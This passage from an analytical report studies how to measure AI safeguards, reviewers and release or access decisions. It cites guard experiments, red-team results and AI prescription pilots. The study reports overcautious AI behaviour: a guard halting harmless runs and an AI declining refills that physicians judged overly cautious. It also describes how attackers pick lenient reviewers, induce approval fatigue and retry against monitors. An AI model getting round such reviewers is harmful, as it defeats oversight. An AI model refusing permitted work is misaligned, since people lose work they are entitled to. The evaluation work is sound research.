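The guard turned one harmful run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe. On single actions, the same guard had correctly labeled 83.8% of those that a separate copy of its underlying model proposed and that were meant to be unsafe, but only 50% of those taken from agents' runs on these tasks. Proposals from its own model may have been easier for the guard to judge, and newer models may do better than these, which are about a year old. Still, the gap is consistent with the suspicion that cases written to be dangerous are easier to judge than those that arise on their own.

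Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, ran a larger comparison of an agent's behavior with and without a guard. The guard adds 15 rules, learned from records of past failures, to the agent's instructions. It advises the agent but can't block its actions. They gave Claude Code, running on a small model, 100 tasks that each contained one step designed to provoke bad behavior. The agent attempted each task three times with the guard and three times without it, starting each time from an identical fresh copy of a project. Reviewers judged how the guard affected each of the 300 guarded runs.

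| Effect of the guard | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some harmless work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Harmless work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and harmless work lost | 1 |

In total, 129 runs became safer, 7 became less safe, and 55 lost harmless work. These results measure both prevented harms and something close to false blocks, which neither a live log nor Anthropic's experiment does.

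Agents don't behave identically each time, so a guarded run may differ from an unguarded one by chance. If every unguarded run had a 69% chance of going wrong (the average in the study), about 21% of pairs of unguarded runs would show an apparent safety gain and another 21% an apparent loss. The judgments about single runs are therefore uncertain, and the reviewers could also see which runs had the guard. But 207 of 300 runs went wrong without the guard, compared with 80 with it, and this difference of 127 is close to the 122 that the reviewers' judgments imply (129 gains minus 7 losses).

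Every task in the study contained a trap, but most ordinary tasks don't. Suppose that 1 in 100 real tasks had one, and that the guard disrupted harmless work across all tasks as often as it did in the study. In 10,000 tasks, it would make about 41 safer and disrupt harmless work in about 1,830, or about 45 for each task made safer. A company that considers one harm as bad as nine false blocks should then reject the guard. The guard would probably interfere less on tasks without traps, but the company would have to run it on ordinary tasks to find out.

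### Attackers who adapt to the reviewer

Someone who attacks an AI agent may be able to choose which reviewer sees the agent's action and change the case after learning who is on duty. Leniency designs then fail, even if the company assigns reviewers at random. Defendants in New York can't choose their judge or change their criminal record after learning who the judge is.

Suppose attackers can tell which reviewer they face. They give up against the strict one and try harder against the lenient one, who approves 30 additional attacks in place of 30 harmless actions. The lenient reviewer now has 150 missed harms, and the marginal harm rate rises from 10% to about 14%. The company would conclude that the strict reviewer blocks 30 more harmful actions than before, but those attacks never reached that reviewer. Even the limits on the total no longer hold, because the two reviewers no longer receive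 the same mixture of actions.

Strict reviewers deterred those 30 attacks because the attackers had an easier target. If every reviewer were strict, the attackers might put their effort into getting past them, and the company's old data would not show how often those attacks would succeed.

Hiding the reviewer's identity helps with the first problem but not the second, because the log still reflects attacks designed for the company's current reviewers, and attackers will change their methods once the company changes its policy. Attackers may also try to make a reviewer more lenient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

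Average detection rates are also less informative about attackers who can try again. If a reviewer has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, it will miss at least one of 50 attempts 92% of the time. If the system stops an agent after three denials in a row, an attacker confined to one session has a 14% chance of getting an attempt through. If the reviewer's misses all come from one recognizable kind of action, an attacker who identifies that kind can succeed every time.

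Red teams can adapt too, and look for such weaknesses before attackers do. Many tests instead use a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models in auto mode. But Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks designed for them. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off, which left the classifier almost nothing to block. For Codex, the attack success rate fell from 19% with full access to 5.8% with Auto-review, but this drop reflects the combined effect of the sandbox and the reviewer.

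A red team that keeps adapting will find a higher miss rate than a fixed test, but the company shouldn't use that rate in the formula for total harm, which requires the detection rate for the mix of harmful actions in the log. Most of those actions may be agents' honest mistakes. The company should estimate accidents and attacks separately, and for attacks it should ask how much effort a determined attacker needs to succeed.

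## Decisions to release a model or grant access to it

Companies that build AI models also decide a few times a year whether to release a new model and, much more often, whether to give an organisation access to a restricted one. Here too, when a company refuses, nobody sees what the public would have done with the model or what the organisation would have done with access. A leniency design might work for access decisions, but not for releases.

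### A release that lasted a few days

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Within days, the company suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related model for vetted organisations. The US government had placed export controls on Mythos 5, and let selected organisations use it again only in late June, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

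Security experts disputed how dangerous Fable 5 was. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos argues that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and have it find every security flaw. In his view, only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. But such demonstrations can show human attackers how to exploit a flaw, as well as help defenders. Fable 5 was public for only a few days, which was too short to settle how dangerous it was, because attackers might take months to use what they had learned.

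### Why a leniency design fails for releases

Suppose a company reviews ten models over two years and releases eight, one of which leads to serious harm. Either or both of the unreleased models might also have done so. Between one and three of the ten were therefore harmful, and the company's detection rate, the share of harmful models it withheld, is between 0 and 67%. These bounds are valid, but they cover only the number of harmful models, not how much damage the two unreleased models would have done.

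The company also can't compare strict and lenient reviewers, because one committee usually decides on every model. Comparing committees at different companies doesn't help, because each reviews its own company's models. If one committee approves more models than another, it may be more lenient, or its company may build safer models.

Even if models could be divided at random between two committees, comparing the committees would require far too many models. Suppose one committee lets a harmful model through in 20% of its reviews and the other in 10%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, each would have to review about 196 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. If the two committees together reviewed one model a month, that would take nearly 33 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

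Harms from releases also spread beyond the cases that a committee handles. When an agent deletes a branch, an analyst can usually trace the damage to one session and its reviewer. But if one committee releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, the hospitals are harmed regardless of what the other committee decides, so the analyst has no unaffected group for comparison.

Harm can also occur after a company withholds a model. If a rival releases an equally capable model two months later, people can do the same harm with that one, so withholding the first may prevent little more than two months of harm.

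### Comparisons that remain

A company can give the same safety evidence to two panels that don't see each other's answers. If the panels often disagree, the decision depends heavily on who makes it. But the second panel, like a shadow reviewer, reveals no new outcomes.

According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, stayed available during the June suspension to some members of Project Glasswing, a program of about 200 organisations that Anthropic had selected for security research. Researchers could also compare how many security flaws these members and similar organisations fixed before and during the suspension. The comparison might show how much the models help defenders, although the suspension was short and Anthropic hadn't chosen the members at random. It couldn't show how much misuse the suspension prevented, because attackers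 can target both groups.

Studies of product approval have more cases to work with. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) examines medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale. Manufacturers later recalled 11% of the devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Recalls reveal problems only with devices that reached the market, just as an AI agent's actions have observed outcomes only if they were approved.

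Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, avoids this problem by comparing types of medical device instead of reviewers. The FDA relaxed its rules for some established types but not others, and Rogers compares how outcomes changed in the two groups. Severe adverse events didn't increase after deregulation, and they fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced greater legal liability. Dropping a review requirement for a whole class of products is closer to a policy on model releases than individual judges' decisions are. But the comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the results may not apply to a new AI model, which may have abilities that no earlier product had.

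### Access to Claude Mythos 5.2

Decisions on applications for access are smaller and more frequent than decisions to release a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but without Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access through Anthropic's verification programs.

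Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the rules for the cybersecurity program. Each organisation submits one application, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. It may refuse an organisation because it can't verify who they are, because their main business isn't defensive, or because someone might divert the model to other uses. The program has three levels of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

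A leniency study of this program would need four things.

| Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Many applications | Serious misuse is probably rare |
| Several reviewers who differ in strictness | The highest level involves joint review with the government |
| Random assignment of comparable applications | Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so analysts must compare them separately |
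| Follow-up of accepted and refused applicants | Anthropic can monitor only what people do with its own models |

A single approval rate hides differences in how reviewers use the three levels. One reviewer might refuse an applicant whom another would admit at the Defense level and a third would grant Red Team Access. A study should therefore focus on one choice, such as Defense Access or refusal. The exclusion assumption would also fail if some reviewers persuaded applicants to improve their security before admitting them, because that could prevent harm without changing who gets access.

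Records can be incomplete even for accepted applicants. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. If lenient reviewers admitted more exempt organisations, the members they admitted would seem to cause less harm than they did.

### Refused applicants who use another model

A refused organisation can still use Anthropic's public models, though their safeguards block most cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It can also seek access from another company. OpenAI has a similar program that gives verified defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). Liu, a security practitioner, reports enrolling in OpenAI's program before applying to Anthropic's (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

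Suppose that two reviewers each receive 1,000 applications at random, and that a researcher follows every applicant for a year.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 900 | 700 |
| Admitted organisations that misuse Mythos | 12 | 6 |
| Refused organisations that do similar harm with another model | 5 | 9 |
| Total that cause harm | 17 | 15 |

Anthropic would record 6 more cases of misuse after admitting 200 more organisations, a marginal harm rate of 3%. But the total number of cases, including those involving other models, would rise by only 2. If admitting an organisation never prevents it from doing harm (monotonicity), 4 of the 6 organisations would have done similar harm with another model, so refusing all 200 would prevent harm by only 2 of them, or 1%.

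This could change how strict Anthropic should be. The other 194 organisations would not have misused Mythos, so the strict reviewer wrongly refuses about 32 organisations for each case of misuse in Anthropic's records, but 97 for each case that refusal prevents. If one case of misuse is as bad as 50 wrongful refusals, the strict reviewer is worse, although the records make it look better. However, legitimate defenders can also use other models, which makes each wrongful refusal less harmful. Anthropic would be too lenient if it accounted for attackers switching to other models but not for defenders doing the same.

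Substitution also makes the effect of refusals much harder to measure. A study would need about 3,900 applications per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12 and 6 cases per 1,000, and about 62,000 per reviewer to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 17 and 15.

### Following everyone who applies

Driving tests show how to follow refused applicants. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2020) compared a new driving test with the standard one. It introduced the new test at 30 offices in southern California and used northern offices that kept the standard test to account for other changes over the same period. The three groups that took the standard test included 257,966 applicants.

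The researchers counted accidents for two years after each application, whether or not the applicant had received a license. Counting from the license date would have excluded people who never got one and missed any accidents that a harder test prevented by delaying licenses. For Mythos, researchers should likewise count from the application date and include harm that applicants do with any model. That would be much harder than counting traffic accidents, which appear in public records whoever caused them.

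A leniency design for driving tests would compare examiners instead of offices. Israel assigns examiners to learner drivers roughly at random, so researchers could compare later accidents among everyone tested by strict examiners with those among everyone tested by lenient ones. Like the patent studies, this resembles a study of access decisions more than one of model releases, because there are many applicants and examiners.

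A detailed test may still predict risk poorly. British driving examiners assess candidates meticulously, but SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, reports that researchers found no marked relation between test performance and crash risk. Similarly, reviewers of applications for model access could agree about an organisation's security controls but be unable to predict misuse.

### What each stage of a release reveals

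Developers often release a product in stages, relaxing the review as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Physicians' review | If a physician would refuse the prescription |
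|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it | The patient never receives it, so there is no outcome |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The patient may already have used it, so the first outcomes appear |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Outcomes exist, but most of these prescriptions go unidentified |

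To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the first stage, the safety record covers only prescriptions that two physicians approved. A perfect record is evidence that the AI and the physicians are safe together, but it doesn't show what the AI would do alone.

In the second stage, patients receive some prescriptions that a physician would have refused, so the outcomes of those prescriptions can be observed for the first time. Nolla checks in with patients every week and reports monthly to the state, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But if physicians disagree with 5% of prescriptions, 500 patients would provide only 25 such cases. Even if none of those 25 patients were harmed, the true harm rate for these prescriptions could be as high as about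 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a physician stops a treatment after a week, its longer-term effects also can't be observed.

In the third stage, the missing information is mostly what the physician would have decided. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and the physician would have refused 5 of the 100 in the sample. The physician would then have refused about 50 of the 1,000. If the reviews of side effects find 2 of those 50, their side-effect rate is about 4%. Each of the 2 should count once, not ten times as a sampled prescription would, because a physician reviews every reported side effect. The physician should also judge them from the original file, since knowing that a patient reacted badly makes it easier to call the prescription a mistake.

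None of these stages tests the AI's own refusals. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, provides some evidence about them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions in the first five months, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals, or about 87 per 1,000 requests, overly cautious. If physicians then renew these prescriptions, the outcomes can be observed, with the AI as the strict reviewer and the physician as the lenient one. Doctronic says it can tune the AI to approve more, but until those outcomes are known, it would be relying on the physicians' opinions.

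The definition of agreement also affects when a pilot can move to lighter review. The first physician agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% for the first such move, so Doctronic would fall short by about seven percentage points on the first measure and about one on the second.

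Anthropic has also widened access to its Mythos models in stages. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and expanded to about 200, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Members had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that the model helps vetted defenders, but adding more of them won't show what applicants who fail the vetting would do with it. The public release of Fable 5.2 doesn't show this either, because its safeguards block many of the uses organisations want Mythos for.

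Anthropic could learn more by admitting a random share of borderline applicants at the Defense level and following both those it admits and those it refuses. Withdrawing access when it detects misuse would limit the harm, but an attacker would still know about any security flaws they had already found.
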